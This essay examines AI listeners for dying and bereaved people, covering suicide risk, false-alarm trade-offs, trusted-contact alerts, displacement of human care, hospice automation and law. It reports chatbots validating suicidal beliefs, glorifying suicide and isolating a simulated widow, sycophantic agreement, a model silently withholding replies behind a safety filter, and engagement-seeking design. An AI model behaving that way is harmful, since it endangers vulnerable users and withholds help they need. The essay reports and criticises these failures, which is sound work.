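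A wish to die can arise without any psychiatric disorder, according to *Definition and validation of the nursing diagnosis label "wish to die"*. *A bioethical perspective on the meanings behind a wish to hasten death* lists reasons found in earlier studies, including physical discomfort, feeling like a burden, loss of dignity and having little support. Some patients fear pain that hasn't started yet, and others want some control over how they die. Who can best help depends on the reason. A nurse can tell a patient who fears choking what she would do about it, but if a man thinks his daughter would be better off without him, the nurse can't do much and his daughter may be able to help more.

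Kremeike and colleagues developed a guide to talking about the desire to die, drawing on interviews with 11 patients and a survey of 149 experts, most of them nurses in Germany. In the guide, the clinician starts with the relationship, then tries to understand the wish, what lies behind it and what the patient hopes to achieve by voicing it. Only after that does the clinician treat symptoms and check for depression. The experts worried that clinicians would work through the draft like a checklist, so the team rewrote its questions as suggestions. Kremeike and colleagues also insist that acknowledging a desire to die is different from agreeing with it. A chatbot made agreeable by training could easily agree with the desire while appearing only to acknowledge it.

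The experts were least sure about raising the subject when the patient hasn't. This was rated as important by 74.5% in the first round and 83.2% in the second. *Withstanding ambivalence is of particular importance*, a further analysis of their answers, reports that the experts feared upsetting people or breaking a taboo. The patients were more positive. Almost all of the 11 liked the idea of a professional bringing it up, and one said they had found it very difficult to talk about. Boström and colleagues add that such conversations don't harm patients when trained professionals hold them, and tend to ease depression.

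None of this evidence justifies letting a machine start the conversation. Kremeike and colleagues give their guide only to people who attend the training course, and they want a relationship to be in place before the conversation. It would be safer for an AI listener to wait until the patient raises the subject. It could then ask one open question, such as "What makes you wish that?", and offer to tell the nurse.

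Suicidal intent is an intention to end one's own life. Many patients who wish death would come sooner don't plan to act on that wish, which can exist alongside a strong will to live. But the wish and suicidal intent do overlap. Boström and colleagues place desires to die on a continuum from acceptance of death to acute suicidality, and stress that these desires change. A calm patient may have a suicide plan within days, and a plan to act tonight is an emergency even if the patient has only weeks to live.

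A lawful request for assisted dying is different again, because the patient is asking a doctor for help under local law, which usually requires assessments and takes time. Ubeira Amaral and colleagues put the desire for such help at 2.5–10%, and their title describes it as distinct from the wish to hasten death. A Canadian patient who asks a hospice tablet how to apply and is given a suicide hotline number will reasonably feel misunderstood. The system should not help her apply or try to talk her out of it. It can tell her that this is a question for her doctor, offer to pass it on, and ask whether anything is making today hard to bear.

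The companion should also leave it to the doctor to explain the law on assisted dying. In one case that Boström and colleagues studied, a health professional explained in person what the law allowed, but the patient and a relative both still believed afterwards that assisted dying was illegal.

### Suicide after a bereavement

Bereaved people's risk of suicide is highest just after the death. *Death of a Close Relative and the Risk of Suicide in Sweden* (Mogensen, Möller and colleagues, 2016) compared the last year of life of 31,059 people who died by suicide with the year before it. Each person served as their own control, which rules out differences between people, such as sex or genes, as an explanation. Forty-eight people lost a close relative in the last week of their lives, compared with 14 in the corresponding week a year earlier, an odds ratio of 3.43. The ratio for the first month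 after a death was 1.77 overall and 3.64 for people who had lost a partner. After six months there was no significant excess. The death of a child raised the risk during the first half-year, while the death of a parent or sibling made no significant difference.

These are large relative increases in a rare event. Pitman, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *The role of depression and use of alcohol and other drugs*, followed 936,070 people in Denmark whose current or former partner had died. Over almost 10 million person-years, 3,733 of them died by suicide, or roughly four in 10,000 each year. Among people whose partner had died by suicide, 0.80% died by suicide themselves, compared with 0.39% of the rest.

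A system that flagged only people bereaved by suicide would miss most of the suicides. Of the 3,733 people who died by suicide, 3,551 had lost their partner in some other way, because other causes of death are so much more common. Relying on hospital diagnoses of depression would also miss most of them. People who received such a diagnosis after their partner's death had almost four times the odds of suicide, but 3,223 of those who died had not received one. Some had probably seen only a family doctor, whose records the study did not include.

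The Danish study *Investigating risk of self-harm and suicide on anniversaries after bereavement by suicide* found no increase in suicidal behaviour in the weeks around the date of the death or the dead person's birthday. A chatbot may have other reasons to remember those dates, but it has no reason to treat sadness on them as more dangerous than usual. The first month after a partner's death deserves far more attention, and by then the palliative care team may already have made its only phone call.

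### An invented example of false alarms

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any alarm for a rare danger. Of 10,000 conversations, 100 involve an acute risk. An alarm with a sensitivity of 90% catches 90 of those 100. If its specificity is 95%, it also goes off wrongly in 5% of the other 9,900 conversations, or 495. In total, 90 of its 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%.

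If the users are dying or bereaved, and their ordinary talk of death lowers the specificity to 80%, the alarm still catches the same 90 people, but false alarms rise to 1,980. The last row of the table is based on 15 minutes of staff time per alarm.

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acute cases caught | 90 | 90 |
| Acute cases missed | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 495 | 1,980 |
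| Share of alarms that are correct | 15% | 4% |
| Staff time | 146 hours | 518 hours |

In the second case a nurse deals with 22 false alarms for every correct one. She will start to skim the alerts and may then overlook one of the 90. False alarms also change what users say. A widow who gets a crisis message each time she says she wants to be with her husband will stop saying it, so the system may miss a later warning.

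A clarifying question reduces false alarms but can also dismiss real ones. Suppose it clears nine in ten of the 1,980 false alarms, but also one in ten of the 90 real cases, because some people deny what they are planning. That leaves 198 false alarms and 81 correct ones, so 29% of the alarms are correct and staff need about 70 hours instead of 518. But the system misses 19 people instead of 10. A hospice has to decide openly how many missed cases it will accept for how much staff time, rather than leave that choice to a software vendor's default settings.

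The system can ease the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms by matching its response to how certain it is. A question is little burden, so the system can ask one at the slightest sign of need. It should need more evidence before it wakes a nurse, and more still before it sends an ambulance to someone who hasn't asked for one.

### How current chatbots respond to suicidal users

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mental health tests for AI that appeared in 2025 mostly sent messages straight to a language model, so they missed the effect of the instructions and features that a company adds to its app. Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested the complete apps. They had a language model play six suicidal people, one of them an elderly widow, in 960 conversations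 of 20 turns each. The person had a suicide plan in half of the conversations and suicidal thoughts without a plan in the other half. A second language model marked each harmful behaviour in the apps' replies, such as validating a harmful belief, glorifying suicide or drawing the user away from other people.

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
| --- | --- |
| Character.AI, three characters | 85.0–92.5% |
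| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps scored 5.4% on crisis referral, and the general chatbots scored 82.9%. The widow fared worst. When she had a plan, the companion apps produced an average of 29.2 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 7.7 for the general chatbots. The highest figure, 33.4, came from a Character.AI bully persona. Few mourners would choose that character, but the average of 29.2 also includes characters set up as a best friend and a therapist.

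Recognising the risk was not enough to prevent harm. Grok 4.3 recognised it in 85% of its conversations but still frequently behaved harmfully in almost as many. Companion apps also listened sympathetically a fair amount of the time, so a user could feel heard without realising that the app had failed her.

The widow's result with each app rests on only ten conversations, a single AI judge scored everything, and real widows may write differently from a model playing one. The tests took place between May and July 2026, and several of the companies have since released newer models. But the gap in crisis referral is far too wide for errors by the judge to explain, and some mourners use this kind of app for company.

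*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do after recognising a crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations, including 21 about grief and 40 about the fear of death, along with a list of what a good reply should contain. The team tested 25 models. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one action the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service.

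In 200 conversations that Rein and colleagues examined closely, the models offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77%. But the help was usually too general, which matters more for a dying person than for most users. Someone whose wish to die comes from uncontrolled pain needs the hospice nurse, and sending them to a crisis line only delays that help.

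More troublingly, in about a fifth of the longer conversations among those 200, the model mentioned a route to help earlier but left it out of its final reply. Models also did no better as the danger became more urgent. One commercially available model returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. It gave no reply in 34.2% of the conversations that showed a pattern of escalating distress, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A mourner who is angry and agitated could therefore get no reply.

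*K-Bench* (2026), another test with simulated patients, reports slightly better results for the best systems. The leading models assessed several kinds of risk very consistently, while weaker ones persistently failed to explore the risk. Together, the 2026 results suggest that the best general chatbots usually recognise a suicidal user and point them to help. None of the three tests was designed for people near death, so they can't show whether a model would distinguish a wish to hasten death from acceptance of it.

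### A phone number or a person the user knows

The referral rate of 82.9% measures only what the chatbots wrote. Liao and colleagues and Rein and colleagues used simulated users, so they could not find out whether real people would have called. The referral counts that some states require won't show this either. There is good reason to doubt that most people call, because the bereaved people who most need help are less likely than others to seek it, and ringing a stranger at night and explaining everything again takes some energy.

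Operators could ask users the next day whether they got through to the hotline. A trial could randomly assign users either a number to ring or a button that connects them, then count how many in each group reach a counsellor. Until somebody publishes such figures, it would be wise to treat a hotline number as the minimum a system should offer.

Another approach is to alert somebody the user already knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature the company began to roll out in May. An adult user can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact themselves. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to have them do so within an hour. If they agree that the danger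 is serious, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way and a request to check in, but no transcript.

The human review is a sensible answer to false alarms, and telling the user first leaves them some control. The idea also fits evidence cited by Boström and colleagues that seriously ill people would rather discuss suicidal thoughts with relatives than with professionals. In two of the cases Boström and colleagues examined, a relative knew of the patient's plan for assisted suicide and the health professional did not.

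OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many people have named a contact, how often the company sends an alert, or what happens afterwards. It also doesn't mention anyone checking that the contact has reached the user, so the feature falls short of a warm handover. An hour is a long wait for someone who has already decided to harm themselves. The feature covers only self-harm, so it would not help a man in uncontrolled pain.

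A bereaved user's trusted contact may be the person who died, since many married people would name their husband or wife and each user can have only one contact. ChatGPT could ask for a new contact when a user mentions the death, ideally in the first week, when the risk is highest. A dying patient may prefer to name a nurse or a friend, even though the obvious contact is often a son or daughter. Feeling like a burden is a common reason for wanting to die sooner, and an alarming message to a son or daughter could make that feeling worse.

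### When nobody needs to be called

A system can also make the opposite mistake of sending people to specialists they don't need. *Curbside Chatbots*, the November 2026 audit, gave 41 models the case of someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier and whose grief was uncomplicated. The researchers wrote the case in the voice of a clinician, a relative and the mourner, and varied the question that followed. When they simply asked what the model would recommend, 6% of replies recommended complicated grief therapy, a specialist treatment. Including the replies to a question about therapies raised the share to 27%.

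Most of these replies were more careful than the percentages suggest. Of the 246 that mentioned the treatment, 211 either reserved it for grief that persisted or said it wasn't necessary yet. When models rated it as a first choice on a scale from −3 to +3, it averaged almost exactly zero, compared with +2.8 for supportive psychotherapy and +1.8 for no therapy at all. Supportive psychotherapy was also recommended in 54% of replies, which is harder to defend three weeks after a death, when most people need company and practical help.

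The wording of the question strongly affected the replies. The meditation app Calm appeared in 1.1% of replies to the open question and 84% of replies to a question about apps. A mourner who asks "Is there some kind of therapy for this?" will therefore probably be told about one, whether or not she needs it. A better reply would describe what the first months are often like and what would be a reason to seek help later, such as still being unable to manage ordinary life after many months. If chatbots send many ordinary mourners to grief specialists, people with prolonged grief disorder will wait longer.

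The audit tested models without the extra instructions and memory that consumer apps have, so ChatGPT users may see different answers. It also tested only single replies. An AI companion that talks to someone every evening can wait, because it will have another chance to notice if the grief doesn't ease.

### Consent, confidentiality and the night

Peter may not want anybody to ring him. If he is sad, or sometimes wishes he were dead but has no plan to kill himself, the system can offer a call and should accept a refusal. If he plans to kill himself tonight, a hospice will usually want to act even against his wishes, and he should know this before he confides in the system. At the start, the system can also ask whom to call by day, whom to call at night and whom never to call, because some patients have an estranged son or a husband they are afraid of.

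The system needs to ask more than once. All the health professionals in the study by Boström and colleagues had talked to their patients about the desire to die, but only 4 of the 13 patients recalled such a conversation when researchers interviewed them, on average more than three months later. People who forget a conversation like that will probably also forget what they chose on a settings page, so the system should repeat the essential point when it acts: "I'd like to ask the nurse to ring you about the pain. Is that all right?"

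The message should contain only what the recipient needs to help. A nurse needs to know that the patient's breathlessness has got worse since noon and what the patient has taken for it. A friend needs to know only that the patient would like a call. Neither needs the transcript, which may include things the patient has never told anyone else. A recipient who needs to know more can ask the patient.

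Many of these conversations happen at night, when services have the fewest staff. The Boston counsellor sent its alerts to a nurse, which works only while the nurse is on duty. Several hospices could share a night nurse, or a hospice could send urgent alerts to its out-of-hours line. Staff should ring every number on the list regularly, including at three in the morning, because numbers change and some lines close at ten. A hospice can also give an ambulance service the patient's address, which a general chatbot may not have.

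If nobody is on duty when someone needs help, the system has to tell them so: "Nobody at the hospice will see this before eight. You can reach someone now on this number." It must never write "I've told the nurse" when it has only left a message in an inbox.

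## Whether machines displace human care

An AI listener can bring in a nurse or a friend only if that person is still available. Substitution, the loss of human care because a machine is in use, can happen in three ways. Users may put off or give up human help. Relatives, friends and volunteers may step back because the user seems to have company. A hospice or insurer may employ fewer people because software now does part of their work.

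| Who seeks or gives less | What would show it | What would not be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | In a randomised trial, people with an AI listener see friends or professionals less than people without one | Heavy users have few friends, since they may have had few to begin with |
| Family and volunteers | Relatives' diaries or volunteer records show fewer visits than in similar households without the system | Users say that they feel neglected |
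| Hospices and insurers | Staff hours per family fall after a purchase, compared with organisations that bought nothing | Staff say that they fear for their jobs |

### Time with other people

The best evidence that AI use reduces human contact comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, randomly assigned, and a browser extension blocked the main services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial. The average increase in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, although the gap between the groups widened during the trial.

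The effect is small, but 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so it can't be due only to people confiding in a machine. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked AI. AI could also replace such requests after a death. For example, a chatbot that shows a widow how to file the tax return her husband always did helps her to manage alone, but also removes a reason to ring her son.

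Participants in the trial knew which group they were in. All had agreed to give up AI in return for $40 a week, so the people most attached to it may not have enrolled. About a quarter of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The trial also can't show how giving up AI would affect people who have no one else to ask for everyday help, such as a recipe.

How the AI behaves also seems to matter. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot or used no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with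 others. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people more likely to feel that they had talked about their problem enough. A mourner who feels that way may not call her sister, who then won't know that something was troubling her.

People's preferences for talking to a human or an AI can shift within a month. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those who discussed personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about such things fell by 10.3%, and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal topics. The researchers asked participants whom they would rather talk to, but did not check whom they actually talked to afterwards.

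Year-long studies are closer to how mourners might use a companion, but worse at separating cause from effect. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the study measured time with people only at the second survey, so it can't show whether the chatbots crowded out friends or people with few friends turned to chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. This is also only an association, although the headline suggests a cause.

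Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and chatbot use may also make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

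*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) reports other experiments, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness. According to a review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), it did so more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The review also describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting another person, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

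Short-term relief also doesn't guarantee a lasting benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to vary its manner from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warmer versions made people about six points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended, but four weeks of use brought no discernible improvement in psychological or social health.

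These results are consistent if the effect depends on what the chatbot replaces. An hour with an AI companion is probably better than an hour of YouTube and worse than an hour with a friend.

### Whether users still see professionals

Surveys suggest that some people who use AI for emotional support substitute it for human care, while others seek more human care. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 American adults under 50. Of those who used AI for their mental health and had ever seen a professional, 28% said they now saw one less often, 57% about as often and 14% more often.

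The 28% who reported seeing a therapist less are easy to misread, because about four fifths of them were no longer in treatment when they answered, and people who have finished therapy naturally see a therapist less. Among people still in treatment, 26% were going more often and 16% less. Half of the 83 heaviest AI users reported going less, which is more worrying, but the group is small. Nobody knows whether AI led them to go less, or they went less for another reason and used AI to fill the gap.

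A poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 42% of people who had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year followed up with a professional. Many of the other 58% may have had a question that didn't need a professional, and others couldn't get to see one, so not all of them replaced professional care with AI. About a fifth of people who used AI for any health question gave the cost of care as a major reason, and about as many had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Measuring displacement would require knowing how many of the same people would have sought care without AI, which a poll can't establish.

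Many people use both chatbots and professional care. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of young Americans, 27.7% of those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had used a chatbot for advice on it, compared with 19.2% overall. Of the chatbot users, 63% had told nobody they used one. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 64% of users in psychological treatment hadn't told their therapist.

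That secrecy could lead people to substitute a chatbot for human care in ways that appointment counts wouldn't show. A dying man may see his nurse as often as before but tell only the chatbot that he is frightened, so the nurse knows less about what he needs. Hospice staff could ask patients and relatives whether they talk to an AI, in the same tone they use to ask about sleep, and whether anything from those conversations would be useful for the team to know.

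### The people these studies leave out

None of these surveys or trials was about dying or bereaved people. Ueda surveyed nobody over 49, and half of the people who returned for Zhang and colleagues' second survey were 26 or younger. People who choose to use a chatbot may also already differ from those who don't. A widow who turns to AI in the first month may have fewer friends, worse insomnia or a family that refuses to mention her husband, and any of these could affect how she is a year later.

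Bereavement could change the results in either direction. Mourners have often lost the person they would have confided in, so there may be less human contact for a machine to displace. But friends tend to offer help in the first weeks and later assume that it is no longer needed. If a mourner spends those weeks with a chatbot, the offers may have stopped by the time she wants them.

For someone who can't leave her bed, the greater danger is probably that relatives and volunteers will let an AI companion replace their visits, because her company depends on who comes to see her. This kind of substitution also has the least evidence. The studies above collected users' accounts of their own lives, but not relatives' accounts of whether they visit less when a patient has an AI companion. Zhang and colleagues do point out that when users withdraw, the people around them also lose company. *Emotional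 Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) found that Reddit users described AI as support alongside, and sometimes in place of, friends, therapists and religious communities, but these are also users' accounts.

A hospice could cheaply investigate whether AI companions displace human care. Many hospices already record volunteers' hours, and they could text one relative of each patient every week to ask how many times anyone visited. If visits fell in homes with a companion but held steady in similar homes without one, that would be the first direct evidence that families withdraw when a companion is present. Relatives may also visit less for good reasons, such as exhaustion, so the hospice would have to ask why before attributing the drop to the companion.

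### When a machine leads people to care

An AI listener could also increase human contact. It can explain that hospice doesn't mean giving up, help a patient word a question for her doctor, or encourage a widower to join a walking group. In the KFF poll, 7% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care, though the poll doesn't show how many of them decided to seek it.

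The Mayo Clinic's program for identifying hospital patients who may need palliative care offers some evidence that machines can add to human care. Alisha Morgan, a palliative care doctor there, told Beresford that the team reached patients more often than it otherwise might have, and that readmissions within 60 and 90 days fell. The program adds to human care because it produces only a list of people to visit. A companion that keeps patients talking does not automatically lead to more human care, which is one reason it was sensible for the Boston trial of the tablet counsellor to measure how much palliative care patients received.

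A trial with bereaved people could do something similar. Researchers would randomly assign recently bereaved adults to receive an AI listener that offers introductions to people and services, the same listener without those offers, or a leaflet. Over the next six months, they would use bereavement services' records to count participants' contacts with those services, and ask participants on a few random days each month whom they had talked to. One friend or relative of each participant would answer the same questions about their contact with the participant.

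Most mourners don't need professional contact, so an increase would not be a success for everybody. The researchers should therefore measure the severity of grief at the start. The best result would be more professional contact among people with severe grief, and no loss of time with friends in any group. If 20% of severely grieving people normally contact a service, the trial would need about 290 of them in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Such a trial would be far larger than any study of chatbots with bereaved people so far, but smaller than several of the trials with the general public.

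### What hospices already automate

American hospices that take Medicare patients must offer bereavement services to the family after a patient dies, but Medicare pays nothing extra for this. Hospices therefore have a reason to cut the cost of these services, and software companies are selling ways to do it.

QliqSOFT's *Hospice Bereavement Outreach* describes a product that sends families supportive texts and emails, check-ins, scored questionnaires and invitations to groups. AI helps sort the replies by severity and passes cases of acute grief to the hospice's bereavement coordinator. CallSphere sells AI voice agents that telephone bereaved families, speak slowly with longer pauses, and transfer the call to a human at any sign of complicated grief. In its marketing, the company rules out letting the agent discuss prognosis. The companies' descriptions are not evidence of how many hospices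 use these products, how well the sorting works or what happens to staff.

The effect on human care depends partly on what families received before. CallSphere, which has a commercial interest in the subject, states that fewer than 45% of hospice programmes reliably complete the full schedule of follow-up. If that figure is roughly right, many automated calls would go to families who would otherwise have received no call. Families lose much more when an automated call replaces one from the nurse who was present at the death, even if the questions are the same.

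Hospices were using substitutes for personal contact before generative AI. *Grief Coach, a Text-Based Grief Support Intervention* (Levesque, Lunardini and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-message programme that helps hospices meet the Medicare requirement. Its first group included 350 subscribers from hospices. Lunardini stressed on The Heart of Hospice Podcast, in *Discover How Grief Care is Being Transformed by Technology* (2026), that text-based support is not AI. The distinction matters for safety because people can check a prepared message before it goes out, but a manager can use either prepared messages or AI to justify employing fewer coordinators.

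Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coordinator telephones 300 families six times a year for ten minutes each. Software that made these calls would free 300 hours a year. QliqSOFT promises that the coordinator will then be "counseling, not dialing". A hospice could use the 300 hours to counsel the families in most distress, who would be better off than before, or it could cut the coordinator's hours by 300. The software would be the same in either case, and families would probably not find out which the hospice had chosen.

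Insurers have even less contact with the bereaved, and there seems to be no published evidence that any insurer has replaced bereavement counsellors with AI. Some already buy support from companies such as Empathy. An insurer that once paid for counselling sessions could start offering an app first and pay for sessions only if the app did not help. To detect this, regulators would need to compare how many sessions the insurer approved, and how long people waited for them, before and after the change.

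*Balancing Efficiency and Empathy* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with nine doctors and two nurses about serious illness conversations in American emergency departments. The clinicians wanted AI to pull together a patient's scattered records, support them during the conversation and write it up afterwards, but they worried about losing human connection and their own control. The paper recommends AI that stays in the background until a clinician wants it. ED GOAL-AI takes almost the opposite approach and asks the patient the questions itself, although Smit Desai worked on both projects.

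The palliative care doctors in Beresford's article also see AI as a helper. Arif Kamal argued that automating paperwork could free up time for compassion, and April Christensen said that nothing would replace human presence. They are probably right about what good care needs. But managers usually decide how to use the saved time, and they could use it either to lengthen visits or to employ fewer nurses.

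### What the law would and would not prevent

Illinois comes closest to a legal ban on machine therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. They may use AI for administration and some supporting tasks, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

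The exemptions for religious counselling and peer support are narrower than they sound. The Act defines the first as the work of clergy and other religious leaders, and the second as the work of people with relevant personal experience. A chatbot is neither, so a company could not safely rely on these exemptions for a "digital chaplain" or an AI presented as knowing what grief is like. The self-help exemption is more promising for companies. An AI companion for ordinary grief may well need it, because the Act's definition of therapy covers services meant to improve mental health as well as those that treat a disorder.

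Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, focuses on what companies build and advertise. Companies may not offer a system programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, or claim that their system can provide such care. Self-help products that make no such claim are exempt here too. More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states and lists restrictions on professional services among their common subjects.

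Laws like these protect the title and work of a therapist. They would stop a hospice in Illinois from replacing its grief therapist with a chatbot, but probably not from replacing a volunteer who phones people to talk, because the volunteer doesn't provide therapy. They also don't guarantee that a therapist is available, so a widow who is protected from AI therapy may still wait six months to see a human therapist.

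The Medicare rule (42 CFR 418.64) requires hospices to run an organised bereavement programme, supervised by a qualified professional, and to make services available for up to one year after the death. Vendors and Levesque and colleagues give the period as 13 months, which many programmes use to continue support past the first anniversary. The rule does not set a minimum number of conversations with a human. A hospice could perhaps satisfy it with mostly automated messages, as long as a professional supervises the programme and it meets the needs in each family's plan. The rule also does not cover families whose relative died without hospice care, including most of those bereaved by accident, suicide or homicide.

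The US Food and Drug Administration regulates apps marketed with claims about users' health according to their intended use, as the Stanford Social Innovation Review notes. A company that says its chatbot treats prolonged grief disorder therefore risks having it regulated as a medical device. If it sells the same chatbot as company for difficult evenings, it can probably call it a wellness product and avoid most of the scrutiny. This gives companies a reason to promise less, which is good for honesty, but it also lets them reach very distressed people without testing the product on them. Even a full review would cover only whether the device is safe and effective, because the regulator has no authority over what a hospice does with its counsellors after buying one.

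### When the company closes

A doctor or hospice that ends a patient's care normally has to give notice and help arrange for someone else to take over. A professional who abandons a patient can lose their licence. A company that runs an AI companion has no comparable duty, and it may close while its users are still grieving.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). State attorneys general objected to the sale of its users' conversations, as TechSpot reports in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needed court approval. In its statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*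 (2026), the company promises that the service will keep running and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

The sale is probably better than a sudden closure for a woman who has been talking to a simulation of her mother on the platform. But a different company will now hold what she wrote about her mother's last weeks. The new owner may change the model, the price or the character's manner, and the simulation could start to sound like a stranger. A bereaved 16-year-old would lose the account. Hospices should note that the process took about eight weeks from bankruptcy to auction, less time than many patients wait for a bereavement group.

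*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines how users experience the end of an AI companion or a disruptive change to it. In a sample of 500 posts, drawn from 307,717 in five Reddit communities about AI relationships, one in ten discussed such an event. Users who saw their companion as very human tended to describe the most intense grief. Those who thought the change was reversible kept trying to undo it, for example by looking for settings that would bring the old personality back. People who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to reach more closure. When an app called Soulmate shut down in 2023, some users held digital funerals.

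The people in the study chose to write about their companions in public, so they were probably more attached than most users, and the study doesn't single out mourners. Still, it is reasonable to expect a closure to be harder for someone already grieving, especially if the chatbot speaks as the person who died, because they could lose that person's voice a second time if the company runs out of money.

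Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that no major platform had planned how its companions should end. They propose four design principles: give users closure, help them rebuild their lives instead of ruminating, treat role-play as practice for real relationships, and encourage ties with people over dependence on the companion. One prototype is a cloud-shaped companion with a limited lifespan that the user knows about from the start. The designs draw on grief theory, including the dual process model, but they are prototypes for discussion and not yet evidence that a planned ending hurts less.

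### Safeguards that outsiders can check

A company's incentives are easier to examine than its promise to complement human care. Shi and colleagues point out that AI companies reward time spent, messages sent and return visits, and they want regulators to separate emotional support from such measures and require independent audits. A hospice can do some of this through its contract by paying a fixed fee per family, forbidding the vendor from training or adjusting the system to lengthen conversations, and asking to see which figures the vendor's product team reports each month. Testers can also say goodbye to the system a hundred times and count how often it tries to keep them talking. The Future of Privacy Forum lists Michigan's Senate Bill 760, which has passed one chamber, among the bills that address the optimisation of user engagement.

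A hospice that buys an AI listener could help prevent unnoticed cuts to human care by committing to a minimum number of human bereavement hours per family and publishing the figure before and after the purchase. Automated messages would not count towards the minimum. Medicare already has a similar rule, which requires hospice volunteers to provide hours equal to at least 5% of the patient care hours of paid staff (42 CFR 418.78). A minimum can't ensure that the hours are kind or useful, and a hospice with a shortage of nurses may struggle to meet it. But families, journalists and regulators can check the number, and a hospice that misses it has to explain why.

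Hospices should measure human contact directly, alongside grief and satisfaction. Once a month, staff could ask each user how many people they had a real conversation with in the past week, and ask a relative how often anyone visited. Without a comparison group, the answers will be hard to interpret, since contact often declines in the months after a death anyway. A hospice could introduce the companion to a randomly chosen half of its teams first and compare the two halves. It should decide beforehand how large a fall in contact would make it stop using the companion.

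The hospice should plan how the service will end before anyone starts using it. Its contract with the vendor should require several months' notice of closure or sale, let users download or delete their conversations, and forbid the vendor from passing the data to a buyer without each user's consent. It should also set aside money to keep the service running during the notice period, because a bankrupt vendor couldn't pay for this itself. Users should know from the start when the hospice's offer ends and be able to finish earlier, since people who chose the ending themselves seemed to cope better. In the last weeks of the offer, a member of staff should ring anyone who still uses the companion often.

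When an AI companion shuts down, somebody should find out where its users went for support. Researchers asked former users of Ash, an AI well-being tool, this question after it left the British market. The answer options in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* included general chatbots, the National Health Service, friends and family, support groups, and no support at all. A hospice could ask bereaved users the same question a month after its own companion shuts down, and telephone everyone who reports having no support.
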